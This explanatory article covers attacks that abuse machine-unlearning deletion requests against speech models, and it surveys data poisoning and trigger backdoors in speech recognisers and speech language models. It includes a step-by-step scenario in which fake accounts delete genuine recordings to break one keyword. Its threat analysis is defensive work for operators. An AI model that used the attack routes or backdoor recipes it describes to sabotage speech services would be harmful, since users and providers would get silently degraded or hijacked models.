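# Attacks that use machine unlearning to make speech models fail on chosen categories

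## How a speech model is made to forget, and how that can be abused

Machine unlearning, or selective forgetting, means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. Providers of speech models need it mostly because people can demand the deletion of their recordings, and deleting a file from a database does not change a model already trained on it. But deletion requests also let outsiders change the model. An attacker can file requests that leave the model unable to handle one keyword, speaker, accent or language, or that switch on hidden behaviour planted earlier. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on a speech model yet. Most demonstrations are on image models, and it is debatable how well they carry over to speech.

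### What speech models do, and why providers delete from them

Keyword spotting detects a few fixed words in a stream of sound, as when a phone wakes at "Hey Siri". Speaker identification works out which known person is talking, so that a shared smart speaker can play that person's music. Speech recognition turns free speech into text, as when someone dictates a message. In all three tasks, a tester can measure accuracy separately for one keyword, speaker, accent or language. Any such group of inputs is a speech category.

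Privacy law creates pressure to make models forget. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the California Consumer Privacy Act and Canada's PIPEDA, all of which include some version of a right to be forgotten. Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues (2025), in *Alexa, can you forget me?*, apply this right to voice assistants, where a customer's spoken commands become training data for the model that predicts what other customers want.

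Speech models keep traces of the people they learned from. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han et al., 2026) tested this on an automatic speech recogniser trained on 100 speakers. A simple classifier judged from the recogniser's internal activations whether five of those speakers had been in the training data, using sentences kept out of training. At the sixth layer, it was right 75% of the time. On a recogniser trained without the five speakers, it was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

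Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Speech Unlearning*, mention reasons to unlearn other than privacy: a company may retire a wake word such as "Hey Google", a voice login system may have to drop closed accounts, or the owner of a commercial recogniser may stop supporting a language.

They also split the work into two tasks, and later papers such as *QR-Erase* (2026) still use the split. Sample unlearning removes particular recordings, while class unlearning removes a whole category, such as a keyword or a speaker. After class unlearning of "Hey Google", the model is supposed to fail on that phrase. After sample unlearning of forty recordings of "stop", it should still recognise the word, because it also learned from everyone else's recordings of it. In outline, the attack is a sample unlearning request that makes the model fail on the whole category, as a class request would.

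What it means to forget a speaker depends on the task. In speaker identification, each speaker is a class, and the system should no longer recognise a deleted speaker. A speech recogniser has no such classes, and Ok and colleagues argue that it should transcribe a forgotten speaker about as well as any speaker it wasn't trained on. Cheng and Amiri set a harsher target of accuracy no better than chance on the deleted data, including for sample unlearning. That target seems wrong for ordinary recordings. A model that was never trained on a particular recording of "stop" will usually still recognise the word, so an operator who forces accuracy on that recording down to chance damages the model even without an attacker.

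### The objective and the standard methods

Cheng and Amiri write most unlearning methods as one optimisation problem:

$$f' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; L_f(D_f) + \lambda L_r(D_r)$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, the training data whose influence the provider wants to remove, and $D_r$ is the retain set, the training data that stays. The forgetting loss $L_f$ falls as the model forgets $D_f$, and the retaining loss $L_r$ falls as the model does better on $D_r$. The factor $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much $L_r$ counts relative to $L_f$; at zero, $L_r$ is ignored. The symbol $\theta'$ stands for the model's weights, which start from those of the original model $f$, and "arg min" means the weights that make the whole sum smallest. The model with those weights is the unlearned model, $f'$.

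The provider picks $\lambda$ and both losses, but the people who file deletion requests pick $D_f$. The formula does not include the model that the provider would have had without the deleted data, so minimising the sum is not guaranteed to produce that model.

Retraining achieves this because the provider discards the model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers judge methods that need less computation against this retrained reference model, which many call the gold model. Koudounas and colleagues consider it generally unfeasible to retrain for every request, and Liu (2025), in *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models*, also objects to the computation needed to retrain large speech recognisers.

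Sharded retraining, which Bourtoule and colleagues named SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), reduces the computation needed for retraining by dividing the training data into shards and training one model on each, with no exchange between them. The models then vote on every input. To delete data, the provider retrains only the model whose shard held it, and can restart from a checkpoint saved before that data was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

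Retraining and SISA are both exact unlearning because the retrained weights are produced without the deleted data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate retraining, usually without a guarantee that it has succeeded.

Gradient ascent is the simplest approximate method. It adjusts the weights to raise the model's error on the forget set, whereas normal training adjusts them to lower error. In the formula, $L_f$ is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign and $\lambda$ is zero, so the retain set is not used. Koudounas and colleagues call the method negative gradients and found that, on one set of English voice commands, it ran about 207 times faster than retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used it to erase chosen phrases from a speech recogniser.

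Error usually has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point near the retrained reference model, and somebody has to decide when to stop. The damage spreads without a retaining term, as it did in Cheng and Amiri's own experiments, but adding one can make it very narrow. Ok and colleagues targeted voice identity by attaching a speaker classifier to their recogniser and running gradient ascent on the classifier, while they continued to train transcription on the retain set. Transcription also failed for the five forgotten speakers. Their word error rate, roughly the share of words the recogniser gets wrong, rose from 8.9% to 99.6%, while the rate for retained speakers and for speakers outside the training data stayed near 7%. The retrained reference model scored 11.05% on the same five people, so nearly all of the increase came from the method rather than the missing data.

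That pattern, in which accuracy falls on one category but stays nearly the same on the others, is targeted degradation. It was accidental here, but an attacker would try to cause it deliberately.

In random relabelling, the provider gives the forget set wrong labels, keeps the right labels on the retain set, and trains on both with the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ equal to one. A deleted recording of "stop" might be relabelled "left", so the model learns to classify it as "left". If the forget set contains mostly one word, the provider trains its own model on many mislabelled examples of that word.

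### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes label flipping, in which an adversary supplies training examples with incorrect labels, as a simple form of it. Some poisoning aims to make a model worse for everybody, which a provider can usually detect from the standard accuracy figures. Other poisoning changes the prediction for a handful of chosen inputs. What NIST calls subpopulation poisoning falls between the two and affects a whole group of similar inputs. This is the nearest established term for making a model fail on one accent or one keyword, but it works through training data and needs no deletion.

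A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sound, a pattern or a voice. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not detect it.

In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) planted backdoors in models that recognise ten keywords. They mixed everyday noises such as rain, a whistle or a bird call into 5% of the training samples and relabelled those samples as a word of the attacker's choice. With rain as the trigger, one of their two keyword models gave the attacker's word for 99.2% of the recordings that contained it. This percentage is called the attack success rate, which many papers shorten to ASR, although ASR also means automatic speech recognition. Accuracy on clean recordings was 92.2%, against 92.8% for a model without the backdoor. Natural sounds like rain can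 also trigger the backdoor without anyone playing them.

The trigger can even be one person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) tampered with the fine-tuning of Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech recogniser, so that it would write "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke. It did so for 90.2% of the real recordings of her held back for testing, and for 1.7% of other people's recordings in the same collection. Two minutes of her real audio, supplemented with a cloned voice, was enough. The attack didn't involve a deletion request, but it shows that a recogniser can be made to fail for one named person while working more or less as before for others.

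### Two senses of "backdoor unlearning"

Cheng and Amiri introduced the term "backdoor unlearning" to the speech literature in one sentence near the end of their paper, in a list of future directions. They use it for a situation in which "an attacker forces selective forgetting to degrade model performance on targeted speech categories". In the next sentence they call for ways to detect data poisoning during unlearning, but they ran no experiment on backdoor unlearning and don't discuss it further.

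"Backdoor unlearning" here refers to targeted degradation without a trigger. If the attack works, the model performs badly on the chosen category every time, for anyone who says the word or has the accent. Elsewhere in the security literature, a backdoor needs a trigger, so readers familiar with that work will expect the term to mean that unlearning installs or activates a backdoor.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists two kinds of attack that exploit unlearning, both of which exist at least outside speech. In the first, the attacker poisons the training data so that a later deletion request activates a backdoor. Some versions use camouflage samples, which are training examples that suppress the backdoor until someone deletes them. In the second, crafted deletion requests make the model misclassify chosen inputs without a trigger. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*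 (2025) distinguishes poisoned requests from clean ones, in which the attacker asks only for the removal of unaltered samples. Clean requests can look innocent, so filtering out suspicious ones does little to stop them.

Anyone who runs a speech model and accepts deletion requests is exposed in principle to both targeted degradation and backdoors, so it makes sense to discuss them together. The distinction still matters because testers find targeted degradation by measuring accuracy in each category, which won't reveal a backdoor unless the test recordings happen to contain the trigger.

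Search results on this topic can mislead because they also include work on using unlearning to remove backdoors. Defenders do this to backdoors they have found, and *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) proposes that attackers use unlearning to erase their own backdoor once they no longer need it.

### A voice assistant that stops recognising "stop"

To take a realistic example, suppose a company sells a kitchen timer that responds to 100 spoken commands, and trains its keyword model on recordings that customers have agreed to share.

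An attacker opens a few hundred accounts and, over some months, uses them to submit recordings of the word "stop" in many different voices. The recordings are genuine and correctly labelled, so if anything they make the model slightly better at recognising the word.

Then the accounts submit requests to delete their data. Each request is valid on its own, because the account exists and the recordings belong to it. To save money, the company pools the month's requests and processes them together, which Bourtoule and colleagues allow for in their design. The pooled forget set contains some recordings from real customers, spread thinly across all 100 commands, and a great many recordings of "stop".

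The company runs gradient ascent with a retaining term. Most of what the model learned from these recordings applies to the word in general, so raising the error on the recordings also raises it on the word. The retaining term counteracts this to the extent that other customers' recordings of "stop" remain in the retain set. If there are many, the model may still recognize the word. If the attacker supplied a large share of the recordings, it probably won't, though nobody has measured how large that share must be for speech models. Full retraining would have removed only the attacker's contribution, leaving recognition of "stop" roughly as reliable as it was before the accounts appeared.

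Before release, an engineer checks overall accuracy. If the old model got 95% on each of 100 commands, and the new one gets 95% on 99 of them and 15% on "stop", the average falls only to 94.2%. A drop of less than one point looks normal after a large batch of deletions, so the engineer releases the update, and customers' timers keep ringing when they say "stop".

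## Working out which attacks a speech service is exposed to

To attack the kitchen timer, strangers needed to be able to add recordings to the training data and have them deleted later. Some speech services allow only one of these, or neither. Others may allow something the timer company didn't, such as letting people upload the file that the model should forget. An operator can therefore rule out some attacks by listing who is allowed to do what.

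### Five questions about the service

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by role: those who contribute training data, those who can request unlearning, and those who can use the finished model. One attacker can hold several roles, and each additional role generally lets them do more. An ordinary customer of a consumer voice product may well hold all three.

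A list of who can contribute to a speech service's training should include customers, volunteers, data vendors, the contractors who label recordings, and whoever trained any model that the operator downloaded as a starting point. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested that last possibility in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*. They took the encoder, which turns sound into numerical features, from a backdoored model, froze it, and trained the rest of the system on clean data. An emotion recogniser built this way still gave the attacker's answer for 99.85% of recordings that contained the trigger, but the backdoor never worked in a transcription system built the same way. Whoever supplied a downloaded encoder therefore counts as a contributor, at least if the service classifies speech.

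The operator also needs to know who can request deletion and whose recordings they can name. A parent, an employer or a rights holder might have standing to request the deletion of recordings that someone else contributed. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) describes an attack on language models that works entirely through the request interface. The attacker has no access to the training data or the model's internals before deployment, and the harm falls on a subject that none of the requests mention. If something similar works on speech models, an operator can't rely on refusing new contributions.

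Exposure also depends on how requesters identify their data. If they pick recordings from a list in their account, the provider unlearns its own stored copies. If they upload files and the provider unlearns those files, an attacker can decide exactly what the forget set contains. A provider may have a legitimate reason to ask for an upload. For example, it may have stored the recordings without names and need a voice sample to find them. That is fine as long as it unlearns the matching stored recordings and discards the sample.

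The attacker's knowledge of the model is harder to determine. Liu, Ye and colleagues use three levels: white-box, where the attacker knows the architecture, weights, algorithms and data; grey-box, where they know some of these; and black-box, where they know none but may still be able to query the model. In the attacks they describe that use altered data, an attacker could make a model worse in general with only query access, but also needed some knowledge of the training data to choose which inputs it would get wrong.

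For speech, a grey-box attacker seems the sensible default assumption. Many of the standard speech corpora are public, as are recognisers such as Whisper, so an attacker who guesses which ones a service was built from can train a similar model and test the attack on it. An attacker who wants to break one keyword may not need a similar model, because anyone can hear which recordings contain "stop". The kitchen-timer attack used no other knowledge.

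Finally, the operator should find out whether training is centralised or federated. In centralised training, the recordings sit on the provider's servers. In federated training, each device trains on its own recordings and sends back only changes to the model. *How secure is forgetting?* (Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues) describes two ways to unlearn in federated training. The server can remove a client's contribution from the shared model, or each client can remove the influence of its own data before it uploads an update. If clients do it, the attacker's own device carries out the unlearning, and the provider sees only the resulting update. Federated training helps protect privacy, but it also prevents the provider from listening to the recordings it is asked to forget. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* cites earlier work that hid a backdoor in a federated model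 until legitimate deletion requests reactivated it.

### Three routes from a request to a damaged model

The answers point to three routes, which differ mainly in what the attacker must be able to touch.

The attacker uploads altered recordings and asks the service to forget them, which changes the model's decisions in a harmful way. The attacker doesn't need to contribute training data. In the attacks of this kind that Liu, Ye and colleagues discuss, the submitted files were not in the training set, so a provider can block these attacks by checking that each file matches one it trained on.

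An attacker can request the deletion of genuine training recordings chosen to do damage, as the owner of the kitchen-timer accounts did, and a matching check will find nothing wrong. These requests can do more than lower accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, describe an attacker who installs a backdoor without poisoning any data, only by requesting the removal of a small subset of their own contributions.

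To plant a hidden backdoor, an attacker contributes poisoned recordings and camouflage samples, then later deletes the camouflage. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* reports a backdoor of this general type on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In some cases, unlearning more than doubled the attack success rate.

The survey by Liu, Ye and colleagues instead separates "direct" attacks, which need no preparation during training, from "preconditioned" ones, which do, and recommends matching checks against direct attacks. Someone who contributes honest recordings and later deletes a damaging selection of them fits neither description well, because they tampered with nothing but the files are in the training set. An operator who relied on this division might install a matching check and wrongly conclude that only attackers who tamper with training data can get past it.

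The survey also mentions borderline cases in which attackers perturb recordings or images without camouflaging them, contribute them, and then request their removal. These attackers need the same permissions as those who delete genuine recordings.

| Route | What the attacker needs | When the harm appears | Shown on images or other non-speech data | Shown on speech, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
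| Altered recordings | A request form that accepts uploads, a provider that unlearns the uploaded files, and usually the ability to query the model | After the provider processes the request | Yes | No |
| Genuine recordings chosen to do damage | Control over enough of the recordings in one category, or the right to have other people's deleted | After the provider processes the request | Yes | No |
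| Hidden backdoor | The ability to contribute poisoned and camouflage recordings, to delete the camouflage, and to get the trigger into the sound later | After the deletion, and only when the trigger is present | Yes, including images | No |
| Ordinary poisoning, for comparison | The ability to contribute or alter training recordings | From the first release; for a backdoor, only when the trigger is present | Yes, including images | Yes |

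As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a demonstration of any of the three deletion routes on a speech model. The closest evidence is the accident Ok and colleagues reported with the five forgotten speakers. It makes the route through genuine recordings look plausible, but an attacker would have to get the same effect through a deletion request form.

The "no" entries probably reflect how little work there is on speech unlearning more than how robust speech models are. Still, image results aren't a sound basis for estimating how likely these attacks are to succeed against an operator's speech service.

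### Why not just poison the model?

Ordinary poisoning acts during training, so the model is already compromised when the provider first releases it. An attacker who can contribute poisoned recordings may therefore not need deletion for the attack to work. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the model poisoned without camouflage samples already had a high attack success rate before any data was deleted. A hidden backdoor is roughly an ordinary backdoor plus camouflage samples, which the attacker must also supply.

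The extra effort lets the attacker keep the backdoor inactive until the provider has tested and approved the model. The provider then activates the backdoor itself through what looks like routine compliance work. Deletion also suits attackers who can't poison the training data. They can use altered recordings without access to training, or genuine recordings, which add nothing malicious to the dataset that screening at intake could detect.

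On the other hand, the attacker now depends on the provider. If the provider deletes files from storage and never updates the model, no damage follows. Retraining from scratch mostly defeats the kitchen-timer attack too, but it doesn't stop a hidden backdoor. Liu, Ye and colleagues write the training set as

$$D = D_p \cup D_m \cup D_c$$

where $D_p$ is the poisoned data, $D_m$ the camouflage and $D_c$ the clean data. Once the provider removes $D_m$, even a perfect method leaves a model trained on $D_p \cup D_c$, which is what the attacker wanted.

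A provider that discovers a backdoor in a speech recogniser may struggle to remove it without making the recogniser much less accurate. *GhostWord* (2026) tested a backdoor on four speech recognition models. Advanced defences based on unlearning cut the attack's success rate to near zero, but they raised the average word error rate on clean speech from 21.9% to 47.2%, which is too high for most products.

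### How hard it is to plant a backdoor in a speech model

The hidden-backdoor attack works only if someone can first get a backdoor into the model. Direct evidence from speech models gives reason to worry that they can.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues attacked SpeechLLM, which joins a speech encoder to a small language model and answers questions about a recording. Their trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click. They added it to some of the training recordings and changed the labels of those recordings to an answer they chose. For transcription, the answer was "This is a malicious sentence."

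| Task | Dataset | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | About 5% | 90.76–99.20% over four encoders |
| Emotion | CREMA-D (acted sentences) | About 8.3% | 98.82–99.41% over four encoders |
| Gender | VoxCeleb2-AE (celebrity speech) | About 5% | 94.41%, one encoder |
| Age | VoxCeleb2-AE | About 10% | 94.20%, one encoder |

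The paper's text gives slightly different figures for gender (95.72%) and age (93.44%), but the difference is too small to matter here. Performance on clean recordings mostly stayed near normal, but gender accuracy dropped from 98.12% to 94.03%.

The LibriSpeech portion used for training runs to about 360 hours, so an attacker who poisons 5% of it must tamper with about 18 hours of speech. A single click had no effect on transcription, so the experimenters had to repeat it every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds throughout the recording. They tried only one sound, at one volume, on one model design. Every poisoned recording also had a wrong label, which a reviewer who listened to it would probably notice.

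Speaker identification can be attacked with much less poisoned data. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used VoxCeleb2 (5,994 speakers) and assumed the attacker didn't know the model's architecture. To make the model mistake other people for one chosen speaker, they added a click to 20% of the segments from 250 speakers and relabelled them. These segments made up 0.85% of the training data, and the attack worked on up to 97.49% of recordings containing the click.

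In another experiment, up to 50 speakers were given a click each, which required poisoning 16.63% of the data. The average success rate was between 60% and 69%, depending on the volume, and individual clicks ranged from 45.67% to 95.04%. Accuracy on clean recordings fell only slightly, from 92.17% to a little over 91%.

The experimenters added the clicks digitally, so nobody knows how well the attack would work with a real pen clicking in a room. The attack also transferred badly to speaker verification, where a system checks a claimed identity, often of someone outside the training data. It mostly succeeded less than 20% of the time there, unless the person under attack sounded very much like a speaker in the training set. If a service takes a speaker's identity from the account that made the recording, an outsider also can't easily label one person's speech as another's.

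Attacks on keyword models need few poisoned recordings in absolute terms. *SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks using Speech Commands, a public collection of short spoken words, and a celebrity speech dataset. Attacks that added noises needed 300 to 500 poisoned recordings per trigger, and those that changed pitch or voice needed 200 to 300. The paper's own method needed only 90 to 130, but it requires influence over how the provider trains the model, which a volunteer wouldn't normally have.

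Checking labels would stop most of these attacks, but not all. In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) left every label correct and slightly altered recordings of the target word until the model's internal features for them resembled those of a different word with the trigger added. The model therefore classifies the triggered word as the target. They report high success on three datasets, although their attacker too can influence the training process.

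The attack triggered by Judi Dench's voice, which Krčo and colleagues published in October 2026, succeeded 97.0% of the time on Parakeet, an NVIDIA recogniser, which was even more often than on Whisper-medium. Four other actors were harder to target, with success rates between 49.9% and 67.7% on Whisper-medium. The tampered material for each target included 18 minutes of cloned speech as well as the two minutes of real audio. The paper gives no poisoning rate comparable to those above.

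This is weaker evidence for the deletion route than it looks, because the attacker controlled the fine-tuning. Training repeated the tampered clips twelve times alongside 3,920 ordinary ones, and a contributor can't make a provider repeat their clips. Yet the preparatory stage, which taught the model to tell speakers apart, was unnecessary for a fixed phrase, since the attack succeeded about 85% of the time without it and 84% with it. So the attack's success came mostly from the relabelled recordings, which a contributor can supply.

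Further training on clean data almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium, but removed it less reliably from a Qwen model. A provider that unlearns with a retaining term also trains the model further, but on a retain set that still contains the poison, so the provider shouldn't count on the same effect.

None of these experiments used camouflage samples. It is not yet known how many a speech backdoor would need, or whether they would keep it inactive through normal training. Someone with enough access to the data can plant a backdoor in a speech model, but the claim that they could hide it until a deletion request arrives is so far extrapolated from work on images.

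### Two example services

Both of these services are invented, and their numbers are only there to make the reasoning concrete.

An association trains a keyword model for a regional language. Two thousand volunteers have each recorded the same 50 prompted words twice, which gives 200,000 recordings, or 4,000 per word. Anyone can open an account, and volunteers can delete their recordings from a page in their account. The association trains the model centrally and publishes the dataset, so attackers know a good deal about the model.

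This service is exposed to a hidden backdoor but not to altered recordings, because volunteers requesting deletion choose from stored files and upload nothing. If the figures for Speech Commands carry over, the attacker would need 200 to 500 poisoned recordings, or 0.1% to 0.25% of the data. Two to five volunteers would normally contribute that many. The attacker would also need camouflage, and would have to get clicks and wrong words past anyone who listens to new submissions.

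An attacker can also use genuine recordings, but the number of fake accounts needed depends heavily on the target. To supply half of all recordings of one word, an attacker would need 2,000 fake accounts on top of the real ones, unless volunteers can choose which words to record. Targeting an accent can take far fewer. Suppose that only 12 of the volunteers come from an island with its own pronunciation. Five fake islanders would then supply 500 of the 1,700 recordings of that accent, or nearly 30%. An operator in this position should worry about its smallest categories first.

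The second service is a company that licenses 300 hours of studio speech from 60 actors, five hours each, and trains a recogniser for call centres. It keeps no customer audio. Customers can query the model but cannot add or delete recordings, so they cannot use any of the three routes.

If a company trains its speech service on a studio's recordings of sixty actors, the actors and studio staff can still damage the model. If the contracts let actors withdraw, one withdrawal removes less than 2% of the recordings, which should do the model little harm. But if only two of the actors have a Scottish accent, one of them withdrawing removes half of the Scottish speech, whether or not that actor means harm. The studio or one of its technicians could also plant a backdoor with camouflage files, then later send a notice to withdraw those files. An attack with altered recordings is possible only if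 the studio attaches audio to the notice and the company unlearns that audio. The company can prevent this by accepting only file numbers.

If the company built its recogniser on a downloaded encoder, it also risks an ordinary backdoor planted by the encoder's publisher, which its own deletion rules do not protect against. If it later starts saving callers' speech to improve the model, those callers become contributors with deletion rights, and the company has to answer the five questions again.

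## Measuring the damage done by honest deletion requests

Even an honest deletion request can reduce a speech model's accuracy. An operator needs to know how much accuracy is normally lost this way, because only damage beyond that amount indicates an attack. If accuracy on "stop" falls by 80 points after a batch of deletions, but an honest batch of the same size would have caused the same drop, then the unlearning method is bad and the drop is not evidence of an attack.

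For any one speech category, the loss has two parts:

$$A_0 - A_U = (A_0 - A_R) + (A_R - A_U)$$

Here $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy on the category, $A_U$ is its accuracy after unlearning, and $A_R$ is the accuracy of the retrained reference model. The first bracket is the accuracy lost because the data is gone, which would occur even with a perfect method. The second is the additional loss caused by the method. Ok and colleagues could separate the two for their five forgotten speakers because they had trained a reference model. About half of the studies on speech did not train one, so their figures give only the total loss.

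### Cheng and Amiri's experiments

Cheng and Amiri used two public datasets: Speech Commands, with 85,000 recordings in 12 keyword classes, and VoxCeleb1, with 148,000 recordings of 1,211 speakers. They started from seven pretrained models, two sizes of Whisper and five wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models (encoders that learn from unlabelled audio). They published only averages over all seven. The forget set was between 1% and 10% of the data. They repeated each experiment five times and allowed no method more time than full retraining would take.

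Besides gradient ascent and random relabelling, they tried three other methods. SalUn relabels too, but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. SCRUB raises the error on the forget set and then repairs the model on the retain set. Bad Teaching trains the model to copy a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set. The keyword results, in percent accuracy, were:

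| Method | Sample unlearning: test | Forget set | Retain set | Class unlearning: test | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.1 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.1 | 12.3 | 52.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 23.5 |
| Random relabelling | 90.4 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 57.3 | 24.2 | 63.1 |
| SalUn | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 42.3 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| SCRUB | 8.5 | 11.2 | 72.2 | 33.7 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
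| Bad Teaching | 8.6 | 10.7 | 72.7 | 41.7 | 53.2 | 46.6 |

If removing one of 12 equally common keywords made the model lose that word completely and changed nothing else, test accuracy would fall by a twelfth, from 96.1% to 88.1%, or 8 points. In the class experiments, random relabelling lowered accuracy by 38.8 points, as much as losing nearly five keywords would. Gradient ascent lowered it to 3.8%, which is worse than guessing.

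The comparison depends on assumptions because the paper doesn't report how many classes each run removed, and the classes may differ in size. If the 10% limit on the forget set also applied here, only one class of average size would fit. Accuracy on the retain set can be judged without either assumption, because that set holds only recordings the model should still get right. It fell from 99.8% to 63.1% with random relabelling and to 23.5% with gradient ascent.

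The results were no better for speaker identification. If the model completely lost the ability to recognize a tenth of the speakers and nothing else, its test accuracy of 68.6% should drop by about 7 points. In class unlearning, the least damaging method lowered accuracy by 16 points, and gradient ascent reduced it to 10.7%.

Two oddities make the figures hard to rely on in detail. First, in sample unlearning of keywords, SCRUB and Bad Teaching kept over 70% accuracy on the retained recordings but under 10% on test recordings of the same keywords. The original model's gap was under 4 points. Averaging over seven models doesn't explain the difference, because a model that had collapsed would pull down both averages. Perhaps the unlearned models had memorised individual recordings and could no longer recognise the words in new ones, but Cheng and Amiri don't discuss this. Second, they attribute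 the damage to the lack of any mechanism for protecting retained data, although their descriptions of both methods include one.

The other oddity is in the results for their proposed remedy, which weights each recording by how difficult it is for the model. They report that performance on the forget set "effectively decreased from 44.7 to 17.3". Neither number matches any forget-set figure in their tables, but both appear in the keyword table under membership inference, a test of whether a recording was in the training data. There, 44.7 belongs to random relabelling in class unlearning and 17.3 to the original model, so going from 44.7 to 17.3 would mean that the remedy had undone the forgetting. The figures may be a mistake or come from a separate experiment. Either way, it would be unwise to plan around this result.

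### How much of the damage is avoidable

Some later results are far better, and the retain set seems to explain much of the difference. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025), in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied the case where a provider no longer has the rest of its training data. Their main model, trained on 3,024 recordings, sorts Italian speech into seven emotions. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on each emotion, so guessing gives 0.143.

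Unlearning 30 recordings by gradient ascent alone cut the test score from 0.902 to 0.228, and unlearning 100 cut it to 0.197. The best variant, which substitutes slightly altered copies of the forgotten recordings for the missing data and penalises changes to important weights, scored 0.702 after 100 deletions. When gradient ascent could also use the real retain set, the score did not fall (0.906).

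The same method, applied to the same 100 recordings, can cause a 70-point drop or no drop at all. An operator therefore has to measure the baseline with their own method and data rather than take it from someone else's paper.

Those 100 recordings all came from one speaker. It is unclear whether concentrating a request on one person makes it more harmful, which matters for hostile requests. Gradient ascent without retained data did more damage when the 30 recordings in the forget set came from one speaker instead of two (a test score of 0.228 against 0.412), but random relabelling did less (0.664 against 0.596).

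A general test can also miss damage. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* tests unlearning on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers spoken questions. The model was trained on 1,000 private answers about invented people, such as phone numbers, and 1,000 harmless ones, such as hobbies, before unlearning the private ones. Before unlearning, it leaked 19.5% of the private answers and got 63.1% of the harmless questions right. Gradient ascent cut the leaks to 0.7% but also lowered accuracy on the harmless questions to 48.9%. A model retrained without the private answers leaked 0.3% and got 65.4% of the harmless questions right, so gradient ascent caused all of the lost accuracy.

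On a general benchmark of speech and audio understanding, the unlearned model's score fell only slightly, from 61.9% to 60.2%. The damage was mainly to the questions that most resembled the forgotten ones. Stopping gradient ascent earlier limited the drop on the harmless questions to only 2 points, but the model still revealed 5.4% of the private answers.

For speaker identification, *QR-Erase* reports much less collateral damage than the 2025 experiments. The method finds the weight changes specific to the forget set and subtracts them, but only in the layers where those changes are largest. On Qwen3-Omni, with a tenth of the recordings as the forget set, accuracy on those recordings fell from 94.4% to 15.7%. Accuracy on retained recordings fell from 93.7% to 86.3%, compared with 21.7% after gradient ascent. An answer counted as right if the correct speaker was among the model's five best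 guesses, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Cheng and Amiri's. An honest request still lowered accuracy on retained recordings by 7.4 points, and an operator would have to allow for that before blaming a requester.

Better unlearning methods also help attackers, because targeted degradation becomes a practical threat when the model still works on everything outside the forget set. Nobody would release a keyword model that gets 57% of words right, so an attack that damages the whole model this badly would not reach customers.

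### What counts as having forgotten

The drop to 15.7% is probably much larger than retraining would produce. The forget set was a random tenth of the recordings, so most of the speakers in it must also have had recordings in the retain set. A retrained model would presumably recognise these speakers in the deleted recordings about as often as in unseen test recordings, on which the original model scored 94.1%. *QR-Erase* reports no results from a retrained speech model that could test this.

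The same reasoning applies to random relabelling, which Cheng and Amiri count as a failure in sample unlearning because the model still got 95.1% of the deleted keyword recordings right. The original model got 96.1% on test recordings that were never in its training data, so 95.1% is close to what one would expect after retraining without the deleted recordings. The score is therefore not evidence of failure, though it doesn't prove that the recordings' influence is gone.

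Successful forgetting can thus mean failing on the forgotten data or matching the retrained reference model. Where a study trained such a reference, its results show how far the two definitions differ:

| Measured on the forgotten data | Original model | After unlearning | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion score on 100 recordings, gradient ascent with the retain set | 1.000 | 0.132 | 0.963 |
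| Private answers given away, gradient ascent | 19.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Word error rate on five speakers, gradient ascent on a speaker classifier | 8.9% | 99.6% | 11.05% |
| Word error rate on the same speakers, identity dispersion | 8.9% | 9.55% | 11.05% |

The definitions agree about phone numbers, since a model can't recite a number it never saw, but they come apart for ordinary speech.

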